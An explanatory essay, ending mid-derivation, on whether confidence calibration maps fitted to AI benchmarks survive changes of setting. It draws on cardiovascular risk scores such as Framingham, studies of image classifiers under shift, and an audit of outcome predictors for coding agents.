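# Whether AI confidence calibration fitted on benchmarks survives deployment, and what cardiovascular risk scores show about it

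## Calibration, recalibration maps and the ways a setting can change

An AI system can give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. The system is well calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Language models are seldom well calibrated without correction. Developers therefore run the model on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), compare its confidence with the results, and fit a small correction that brings the two closer together. The correction is almost guaranteed to work on the benchmark because it was fitted to those results, but it may not work for other users, other tasks or later dates.

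Epidemiologists faced the same problem decades earlier. A clinical risk score is a formula that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, into the probability of an event, such as a heart attack within ten years. Researchers build a score in one population and doctors use it in another, where the disease may be rarer or the treatment better. Risk scores and an AI system's confidence are both probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome that somebody can check later.

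### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. One way to estimate confidence in an answer is to combine the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this for models that repair computer programs. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, the arithmetic mean gives a confidence of 0.79, the geometric mean 0.73, and the minimum 0.40. The minimum worked best for program repair, plausibly because one wrong token can break a whole program.

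Raw token probabilities also tend to cluster near 1. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, a 2026 study of mathematical questions, attributes this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for judging whether a finished answer is correct. For the same reason, Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, distinguish calibration on the next token from calibration on the correctness of an answer. They note that language models are fairly well calibrated on both after their first training phase, but that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damage this calibration.

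One can also ask the model for its confidence, either by requesting a probability along with the answer or by showing it a proposed answer and requesting the probability that it is true. The number depends on the wording of the prompt. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that slightly different prompt templates gave scores that barely correlated, at least in the five small models they tested.

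The remaining option is a separate predictor of correctness. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), this is a linear probe, a logistic regression that takes the model's internal activations as input and returns the probability that the answer is right. A probe can do better than the model's stated probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the average gap between confidence and observed frequency on forecasting questions was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. Which source is best in general remains unsettled. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier comparisons reached different conclusions, and the best source can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

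The probe is the closest relative of a clinical score. A typical risk score, in the notation of *External validation of clinical prediction models*, has the form

log(p/(1−p)) = α + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

where the X's are facts about the patient and the β's are fixed weights. Put activations in place of the patient's age and blood pressure, and this is the probe. The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above and negative below, and nearly all recalibration happens on this scale.

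### Calibration is not ranking

A score can rank cases correctly and still give wrong probabilities. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases. The c-statistic measures it as the proportion of pairs, each with one case that turned out true and one that did not, in which the true case had the higher score. For yes-or-no outcomes, this equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

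One risk score can have better discrimination than another but worse calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a validation of two British cardiovascular scores in two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would have selected.

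Any strictly increasing function of a score keeps every pair of cases in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC, however much it changes the scores themselves. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which tests language models as judges of other models' answers, proves this for every domain at once. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would give a woman almost certain to have cancer a risk under 1%, but would leave the AUROC unchanged.

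The 2019 paper distinguishes four levels of calibration. Mean calibration means that the average prediction matches the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that predictions are, on average, neither too extreme nor too moderate. Moderate calibration is the property described in the opening paragraph, that events predicted with 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Strong calibration requires the predicted probability to match the event rate for every combination of patient characteristics, which the paper describes as utopian. The difference between moderate and strong calibration matters a good deal when the setting changes.

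### The two-parameter map

A recalibration map is a function that turns a raw confidence p into an adjusted confidence q without touching the model. The standard one has two parameters:

logit(q) = a · logit(p) + b

The slope a makes all predictions either more or less extreme, and the intercept b raises or lowers them all. The map raises the old odds to the power a and multiplies the result by eᵇ.

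Temperature scaling is the version with b = 0. The slope is written as 1/T, where T is the "temperature", and a T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought it into deep learning. Platt scaling leaves both parameters free. Medical statisticians call the same procedure logistic recalibration. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations*, a study of cardiovascular risk equations in 9,532 Chinese adults, uses exactly the formula above. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea behind these methods to the statistician David Cox, who used the slope as a test of calibration in 1958. Variants of his test are still common in medical research.

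To fit the map, a developer needs cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. The developer usually chooses the a and b that minimise log loss, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. In a small fitting set, the model may happen to make no errors. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the best temperature is then zero, which raises every confidence to 100%.

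For example, suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0. A raw confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Setting a to 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. Changing b to −1.5 then multiplies the odds by about 0.22, which lowers them to 0.67 to 1 and the confidence to 0.40.

| Raw confidence | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
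| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Temperature scaling could not have produced the 0.40. A raw confidence above 0.5 has a positive logit, and multiplying it by a positive slope keeps it positive, so the scaled confidence stays above 0.5. If a system is right only 40% of the time when it reports 90%, temperature scaling can lower the reported figure towards 50% but not below it. Mattei and Loureiro prove a general form of this for classifiers with any number of classes: among maps that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes which class ranks first. People usually consider this an advantage because it preserves accuracy, but it also means that the method cannot correct a wrong decision. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), where language models answered yes or no about causal links, higher temperatures improved the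 calibration of one overconfident model without changing any wrong yes to a no.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases, so it can follow bends that two parameters miss. It typically needs more than 1,000 labelled cases, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook (Roitman, 2026). The flat steps also create ties between cases that used to have different scores, which can change the AUROC slightly. Platt scaling can have a similar effect when data are scarce. Afrin and Shihab fitted it on 24 items at a time, and in about a fifth of the fits the slope was close to zero, which gives every answer nearly the same confidence.

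### Two different intercepts

Medical papers report a "calibration intercept", or calibration-in-the-large, which the analyst gets by fixing the slope at 1 and fitting only a constant, so it is not the b in the formula above. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* includes both procedures: one update adds a constant to the old model's logit, and the other fits the intercept and slope together.

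The two intercepts can differ greatly on the same data. Suppose an AI system reports 90% confidence on half its answers and 99% on the rest, but the true frequencies of correct answers are 75% and 91%. Fitting the slope and intercept together gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. Fixing the slope at 1 instead gives an intercept of about −1.4, because the intercept alone must lower the average confidence from 94.5% to the actual accuracy of 83%.

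The effect of the slope also depends on where the scores lie, because the slope moves probabilities toward or away from 50%. A slope of 0.5 lowers the confidence of an AI system that mostly reports 90% and above, but raises a cardiovascular risk of 5% to 19%. An intercept from a cardiology paper is therefore not comparable with one from a Platt fit until one knows how each analyst treated the slope. The name of the method does not always make this clear. In the Chinese cardiovascular study, "intercept-only" recalibration meant dividing every probability by the ratio of predicted to observed events, which is not a constant shift on the logit scale.

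### Measuring the error

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the easiest measure to read. It is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities, though some papers report the inverse. In a validation on 894 women, ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model had predicted. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the ratio, and Afrin and Shihab construct a case where they cancel completely. Half the scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75. The ratio is exactly 1 both in a domain where the observed frequencies match the scores and in one where the frequencies are swapped, so that answers scored 0.75 are right a quarter of the time.

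Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. To compute it, the analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. In the swapped domain, ECE is 0.5. But ECE depends on how the analyst chooses the bins, and it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It also runs too high in small samples. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains the mechanism for a smoothed version of ECE. Estimates of a small error scatter on both sides of zero, and taking absolute values makes the negative ones positive. In the paper's illustration, a true error of 0.010 is estimated as 0.025 on average. The bias is worst for small samples and well-calibrated models,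 so a small local test can make a good model look poorly calibrated.

A more serious problem is that a system can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence scores are useless. If 60% of answers are right and the system reports 60% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Something close to this happens in practice. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that Platt scaling and a related method often cut a version of the calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but produced confidence scores that were correct on average and uninformative.

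The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), does not reward this trick in the same way. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. It is a proper score, meaning that the true probability gets the best result on average. Roitman gives an example in which the true chance is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 scores 0.25, so the score does not distinguish the overconfident answer from the overcautious one. The score also combines calibration with discrimination and depends on the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. Where only 10% of cases are positive, a system that always answers 10% scores 0.09, so Brier scores from settings with different base rates are hard to compare.

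In the 2024 overview, Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX and computed all of these measures before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration-in-the-large intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |

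The ratio of 1.00, the intercept of 0 and the slope of 1 were guaranteed, because the map was fitted to these 894 women and then scored on the same women. A recalibrated AI system looks equally good on its own benchmark for the same reason. Recalibration left the AUROC unchanged, but it changed which patients fell below the 10% risk that doctors often use as the threshold for more extensive surgery. It raised the predicted risks, so the share of women with benign tumours who fell below that threshold dropped from 64% to 42%.

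### Three ways a setting can change

The source is the setting where someone fitted the map, and the target is the setting where someone uses it. Statisticians distinguish three pure ways a target can differ from the source.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the chance of the outcome for any given case stays the same. A hospital may receive older patients than the one where researchers built a risk score, but a patient of a given age and blood pressure has the same risk at both. Similarly, an AI system's users may ask more law questions and fewer arithmetic questions than the benchmark contained.

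A change in the mix of questions would not harm a strongly calibrated score, but it can make a recalibration map wrong, because the map's only input is the score. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 both to arithmetic answers that are right 90% of the time and to legal answers that are right 60% of the time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the fitted map converts 0.8 to 75%. If nine in ten of the users' questions are legal, answers scored 0.8 are right 63% of the time, even though no single question has become harder.

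In label shift, the base rate changes but the cases within each outcome group look the same as before. For example, a disease may be rarer in the target setting, while patients who have it present in the usual way. A score from a high-incidence setting will then overestimate risk, as Van Calster and colleagues note in the 2019 paper. Afrin and Shihab built an AI example from real judging records by lowering the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points while keeping the correct and wrong answers each typical of their group. Pure label shift multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score, so a new intercept is enough to correct for it.

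In conditional shift, the chance of the outcome changes for the same case. EuroSCORE, a score for the risk of death in heart surgery, eventually predicted more than twice the mortality that hospitals observed. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, attribute this to changes in both patients and practice. To the extent that surgery had become safer, a patient with the same characteristics now had a lower risk. Conditional shift also affects AI systems. After an election replaces an office-holder, a model with fixed knowledge still names the previous one with the same confidence, and the answer is now wrong. The swapped domain in Afrin and Shihab's construction is an extreme case.

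A change of measurement can have the same effect. If a new laboratory kit reads a biomarker too high, a given reading no longer corresponds to the same risk. When a model is asked to state its confidence, the prompt is part of the measurement, as the kit is for the biomarker. The result of Ghosh and colleagues gives a developer who rewords the request for a probability some reason to doubt that the old map still applies, even if the questions and the model are the same.

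Real changes of setting usually involve more than one kind of shift. The 2019 paper describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was built at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of the patients had the disease, and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The predictions in Innsbruck were too high, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Label shift alone would have made them too low, so a correction based only on the two base rates would have raised predictions that were already too high.

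## The view that calibration belongs to one setting and must be established again in each

Many medical statisticians would find the Innsbruck result unremarkable. In their view, calibration belongs to a score and a setting together, so anyone who brings a score to a new place has to establish its calibration there. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) hold this view without exceptions in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. If a score had been tested on recent data in dozens of places and had done well in all of them, they would be reassured, but would not take that as a guarantee for the next hospital or the next few years. They recommend that every hospital test a score locally before adopting it, then monitor it and update it if its calibration has gone wrong.

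*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methodological guide, objects to the word "validated" because readers may take it as approval for clinical use. Many scores that have been through some validation still perform poorly, more often in calibration than in discrimination.

### Why one place differs from another

Patients differ between hospitals, even those with the same admission rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A risk score accounts for some of the characteristics behind these differences, such as age, but it often misses others, as Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019.

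Calibration can differ greatly between settings. The 2023 paper cites a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19. Researchers tested it in 24 cohorts from 16 countries and found 0.65 deaths overall for every death predicted. For a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could not know in advance whether it would predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred or only about half as many.

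Measurements differ too. When 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy came from systematic differences between the clinicians, some of whom asked about it more thoroughly than others. More careful measurement can even make a score's predictions worse, because its weights were fitted to rougher measurements.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers matched fractured and unfractured hips on patient traits such as age and sex, and on scan details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the c-statistic fell to 0.52, barely above chance. The network had apparently relied on the circumstances of the scan, which would differ at another hospital.

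Care also changes over time, as EuroSCORE's growing overestimates of risk in heart surgery showed. A score can itself change care. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, some of the predicted events never happen, so the predictions look too high.

### An American score in British towns

The Framingham equations predict coronary heart disease from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and a sign of heart enlargement on the electrocardiogram. They come from 5,573 men and women in the Framingham heart study in Massachusetts and its offspring study, and guidelines in Britain and elsewhere in Europe recommended tools based on them. Brindle, Emberson and colleagues (2003), in *Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men*, applied the equations to 6,643 men from 24 British towns. The men were 40 to 59 years old and free of cardiovascular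 disease when they joined the study in 1978–80. The researchers compared the predictions with what happened over the next ten years:

| Outcome within ten years | Predicted | Observed | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from coronary heart disease | 270 (4.1%) | 183 (2.8%) | 47% |
| Any coronary event, fatal or not | 1,062 (16.0%) | 677 (10.2%) | 57% |

National policy in England and Wales was to offer treatment at a ten-year risk of 30%. The equations put 444 of the men above that threshold, and their average predicted risk was 36%. Only 106 of them, or 24%, had a coronary event.

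Brindle and colleagues doubt that overfitting caused the error, because the equations use few risk factors relative to the number of events they were fitted to. They think the two populations had different risks. Coronary mortality in England and Wales in 1980 was 30% lower than in the United States in 1970. Within Britain, the error was larger in the south of England, the Midlands and Wales than in Scotland and the north of England, where the disease was more common.

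In other groups the error disappeared or changed direction. Predictions closely matched events in a Scottish drug trial whose participants had an unusually high risk. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* followed 2,193 people with a mean age of 73.5 and found that the Framingham score underestimated risk by 51% in women and 8% in men. No single description of the score's calibration would have been accurate for all these groups.

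In the British study, the relative error was about the same at every level of risk, so dividing each predicted risk of death by 1.47 removed most of it. A 5% risk, for example, became 3.4%. Calling the score's calibration wholly local may therefore seem exaggerated, since one number can correct most of the error. A defender of the view can reply that the number came from British deaths and could not have been worked out from the American data. A single divisor for the whole country would also have been too small for the south of England and too large for Scotland.

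### How often risk scores fail elsewhere

The Framingham record does not show how common such failures are. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External validations of cardiovascular clinical prediction models*, searched for published external validations of 1,382 cardiovascular models, meaning tests on patients other than those used to build the model. They found 2,030 such tests, but none for 807 of the models (58%).

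The published tests may also be unrepresentative. Some journals require an external validation for every new model, and Van Calster and colleagues suspect that this encourages researchers to report a favourable result from one place. *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies*, a review of tests of one Framingham rule, found that additional tests did not always strengthen the evidence that the rule generalises.

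Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested published models themselves. They looked for clinical trials that had recorded every input a model needed, and found at least one for 104 of 674 candidate models. This gave 158 tests, on patients with heart failure, patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related conditions), and people at risk of cardiovascular disease.

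The median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the trials. Trials tend to admit a narrow range of patients, however, and similar patients are harder to rank. To separate this effect from errors in the models, Gulati and colleagues calculated the c-statistic each model would have reached in the trial if all its predictions there had been correct. The median was 0.68. By this reasoning, the mix of patients explains the fall from 0.76 to 0.68, and errors in the models explain the rest. (Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper attributes about a third of the loss to the mix of patients, which seems to swap the two shares.) Comparing the tests one by one, Gulati and colleagues attributed about half the loss to each cause.

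Calibration was also poor. Slides on the same project from OHDSI (2021), a research network for health data, give a median calibration slope of 0.64, with the middle half of the tests between 0.48 and 0.84, so predictions were too extreme in most tests. In the median test, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was half the outcome rate. If 12% of the patients in a trial have the outcome, a gap of that size means predictions are off by six percentage points on average.

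Clinical experts also graded how closely each trial's population resembled the one used to develop the model. In the 57 of 158 tests where they saw no clinically relevant difference, the median calibration slope was 0.77, compared with 0.59 in the other 101. This gap fits the view that calibration belongs to one setting. But if the setting were all that mattered, the slope in closely matched populations should have been near 1.

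Overfitting is a likely reason for the shortfall. A model with too many inputs for its data picks up chance patterns, so its predictions are too extreme for any new patients, including those at the hospital that built it. The COVID-19 model shows a similar pattern. The 95% prediction interval for its calibration slope in a new cohort was 0.34 to 0.66, so the slope was likely to be too low wherever a hospital used the model. Errors of this kind come from the model rather than the setting, and better development could remove some of them before deployment.

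Gulati and colleagues tested whether the models would do harm by measuring net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. If the result is worse than treating everyone or treating no one, doctors would do better without the model. The penalty depends on the risk at which doctors start treatment, so the researchers tried every threshold from half to twice the outcome rate. They found that 91% of the models did worse than one of these two policies for at least one threshold in that range.

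The 91% includes every model that risked harm at even one threshold, so it isn't the share of actual uses that would harm patients. The risk of harm was greatest at thresholds far from the average risk, and updating the models with data from the trials reduced it substantially.

How well a model's calibration carries over depends a great deal on the new hospital. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, using data from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan on patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models on each hospital's patients to predict recurrence within five years, tested them on patients from the other hospitals, and measured the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk.

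At Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, 22% of the patients who had surgery without chemotherapy survived five years without a recurrence. Models trained on these patients had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the survival rates were 25% and 24%. In Graz, where the rate was 62%, the error was nearly 0.35. A developer who had tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported successful external validations on two continents for a model that was badly wrong in Graz.

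Among the surgery-only groups, the rank correlation between the difference in five-year survival and the calibration error was 0.80. This partly follows almost automatically, because a model's average prediction starts near the survival rate at the hospital where it was developed, and the survival figures for Baltimore and Graz are 40 points apart. A more elaborate measure that also compared the patients' characteristics did no better. Its correlation was 0.61 in these groups, and both measures reached 0.74 among patients who also had chemotherapy.

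Bertsimas and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital unable to recalibrate should choose the published model whose original patients had outcomes most similar to those of its own patients. A model chosen this way can be well calibrated and still give little help in deciding whom to treat. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, another low-risk hospital, but gave nearly every patient there a risk between 20% and 45%.

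### Recalibration maps on image classifiers

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues brought the question to deep learning in 2019 with *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?*, which evaluated uncertainty estimates under dataset shift. But according to Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, most researchers continued for a long time to test new calibration methods on data from the same source as the fitting data. Their study and another from 2025 tested the methods under shift and reached different conclusions.

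Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, took six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They fitted temperature scaling and three more-flexible calibration maps on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set and tested them on the rest. They also tested the maps on copies of the photographs, each with one of 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur or compression, at one of five levels of severity. The other two test sets were ImageNet-V2, which contains different photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural images selected because an older classifier gets them wrong.

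The maps worked well on undamaged photographs. For ConvNeXt, one of the three newer classifiers, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. The maps also helped the newer classifiers when the damage was mild. But at the two highest levels of severity, all four maps made calibration worse for EVA, another of the newer classifiers. Temperature scaling raised its error by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5.

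This happened because the newer classifiers were underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the maps raised their confidence. Damage to a photograph generally lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time but reports 75% confidence, and a map raises its confidence to 85%. On damaged photographs its accuracy falls to 70%, while its confidence falls only to 72% without the map and 82% with it. Its confidence is then 2 points too high without the map and 12 points too high with it.

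ResNet and the Vision Transformer belong to an older generation of classifiers that tends to be overconfident before correction. The maps still improved their calibration on both sets of new photographs, though less on ImageNet-A. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and they worsened EVA's on both. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier may matter more than the choice of map. Even when a map had worsened their calibration, the newer classifiers generally had a lower calibration error than the older ones.

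Roschewitz and colleagues are more favourable to maps. They distrust results from artificially damaged images, so they trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations. The single models that were best calibrated under shift were those whose maps were fitted with some irrelevant images. The researchers added about 10% more images to the usual labelled set, all photographs of textures, and assigned them equal probability for every class. Plain temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

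The improvement came with worse calibration in the original setting on several tasks. Using the texture images with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, often worsened calibration under shift too.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the advice. Fitting on images with no correct class raises the temperature, which lowers confidence on all other images too. Adding such images should therefore help if the model is overconfident in its new setting, and shift usually pushes models in that direction. EVA's maps raised confidence instead, because they were fitted only on photographs on which EVA was underconfident. If this explanation is right, a map can still work after a shift if the new setting needs a correction in the same direction as the old one, but does harm if it doesn't. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

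### Whether failure is the rule or the exception

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a more recent use of confidence, deciding when to stop a coding agent early. Coding agents are language models that work through a programming task in many steps. Long runs are expensive, so developers want to stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear. A separate predictor reads the steps so far and gives one confidence that the run will succeed and another that it will fail. The run stops when either reaches 0.95 after Platt scaling.

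The data were 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. For each of the 45 pairs of models, Cao trained a predictor and fitted its calibration map on the other eight models, then applied both unchanged to the pair. A model's gap is the predictor's average confidence when it stops one of that model's runs, minus the share of those predictions that came true.

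If calibration had to be established again for every agent, we would expect the gaps to differ widely between agents. Cao's preset criterion for broad differences included a median difference of at least 0.05 within pairs. The median was 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures, so the study did not support broad differences. Two combinations of agent and predicted outcome were clear exceptions. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, had a median gap of 0.14, and predictions of failure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a median gap of 0.11. Both gaps kept the same sign whichever other model was left out, and across different halves of the tasks. In an earlier step of the audit, the predictor was about 97% confident when it stopped GPT-5 mini's runs as predicted successes, but 78% of those runs succeeded.

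The small medians are weaker evidence for transfer than they look. With ten agents, one outlier affects only 9 of the 45 pairs, and two affect 17, so the median can stay low however large their errors are. Any error shared by both agents in a pair also cancels out of the difference. For predicted failures, the uncertainty interval reaches 0.064, so the data do not exclude a difference above Cao's threshold.

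The gaps also rely on information that a developer would not have. Before comparing them, Cao adjusted the confidence for each new agent's true success rate, which requires the agent's own results. In the earlier step, this adjustment reduced the overall gap for predicted failures from 0.106 to 0.042. Much of the apparent success of transfer for failures therefore depends on already knowing the base rate in the new setting.

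Cao then repeated the test on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, with 29 models and predictors trained on runs from that benchmark. For predicted failures, 27 of the models had enough cases to measure, and their median absolute gap was only 0.010. The results do not show whether the two exceptions persist for the same agents across benchmarks. The predictor's confidence never rose high enough to stop a GPT-5 mini run as a success, and the 45 predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a gap of 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Cao also did not apply a predictor trained on one benchmark to the other, which would have been a harder test of transfer.

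How often calibration fails therefore seems to depend on how much changes at once. Cao changed the agent but kept the tasks, and large errors were confined to a few cases once the base rate was known. The move from Baltimore to Rotterdam was also a small change, since the hospitals performed the same operation on patients with similar outcomes. In the trials that Gulati and colleagues used, the patients, the way they were recruited and the period could all differ from those used to develop the model. Calibration usually failed in these trials, with three quarters of the slopes below 0.84.

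If failures are concentrated in a few settings, a developer could save effort by identifying those settings beforehand. Comparing survival rates did this fairly well among the surgical hospitals. Comparing success rates would not have been enough for the coding agents, because the two large gaps remained after adjusting for those rates, and Cao did not find their cause. A developer who adds an eleventh agent would need to label some of its runs to find out whether it is another exception.

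## The view that the ranking carries over and only the level needs resetting

Dividing every Framingham prediction by one number removed most of the error in the British towns. International cardiovascular practice relies on such corrections. The premise is that smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol each multiply a person's risk by much the same amount everywhere, while the frequency of the disease varies a great deal. A score from one country should then rank people in another country in roughly the right order, even if all its probabilities are too high or too low. Van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take this position in *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, a review of the scores that guidelines recommend.

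People who hold this view agree that an imported score is often badly calibrated, but they disagree with Van Calster and colleagues about what local data are needed to fix it. If only the level is wrong, published statistics on disease rates and average risk factors can correct it, and nobody has to follow local patients for ten years.

### Evidence that the risk ratios are similar

The best evidence comes from *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* (Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues, 2019). To build the charts, it pooled data on 376,177 people from 85 cohorts and estimated hazard ratios, which measure how many times higher the rate of events is with a risk factor than without it. For 60-year-old men, smoking multiplied the rate of coronary events by 1.76, and each additional 20 mm Hg of systolic blood pressure multiplied it by 1.30.

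These ratios varied somewhat between studies, but Kaptoge and colleagues found no evidence that they differed by region or by when people enrolled. However, 66% of participants lived in Europe and 23% in North America, and most of the others were in Japan and Australia. When the researchers refitted the model to a separate group of Asian and Pacific cohorts, the new ratios were broadly similar, and the refitted model ranked people there almost exactly as well as the original.

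The ratios change with age. In women, smoking multiplied the rate of coronary events by 5.58 at age 40 but only 2.05 at age 70. The WHO model allows for this, but a simpler model with one ratio for all ages would give different results in young and old populations, even if smoking did the same harm in both.

An earlier test in the United States also supports the premise. *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (D'Agostino, Grundy and colleagues, 2001) applied the Framingham equations to 23,424 people in six other cohorts. Predictions of coronary events within five years were reasonably accurate for white and black men and women, but too high for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. After the researchers adjusted the equations for each group's risk factors and underlying rate of disease, the predictions worked well for these groups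 too.

### Replacing the baseline

Many cardiovascular scores use a survival model, which has a slightly different form from the logistic formula given earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, write it as

p = 1 − S₀^exp(Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ))

Here S₀ is the proportion of people with average risk factors who remain free of the disease for ten years. Each xᵢ is one of the patient's risk factors, x̄ᵢ is the population average for that factor, and βᵢ is the logarithm of its hazard ratio. The whole exponent is the patient's hazard relative to that of an average person.

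To move the score to a new population, an epidemiologist keeps every β, replaces each x̄ᵢ with the new population's average for that risk factor, and replaces S₀ with that population's ten-year disease-free survival at those averages.

Liu, Hong and colleagues reset the level of the Framingham risk score for China in 2004, using a cohort of 30,121 adults aged 35 to 64. The review *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* gives ten-year rates of coronary disease of 8.0% for men and 2.8% for women in Framingham, compared with 1.5% and 0.6% in the Chinese cohort.

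If the average man's risk is 8% in Framingham and 1.5% in China, the original score gives a man with three times the hazard of the average Framingham man a risk of 1 − 0.92³, or 22%. With the Chinese baseline, this becomes 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. The average risk factors also matter, because the same man is further above the local average if Chinese men have healthier risk factors overall. If his hazard is four times that of the average Chinese man, his risk is 1 − 0.985⁴, or 5.9%.

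Rearranging the formula shows why none of this can change the ranking:

ln(−ln(1 − p)) = [ln(−ln S₀) − Σ βᵢx̄ᵢ] + Σ βᵢxᵢ

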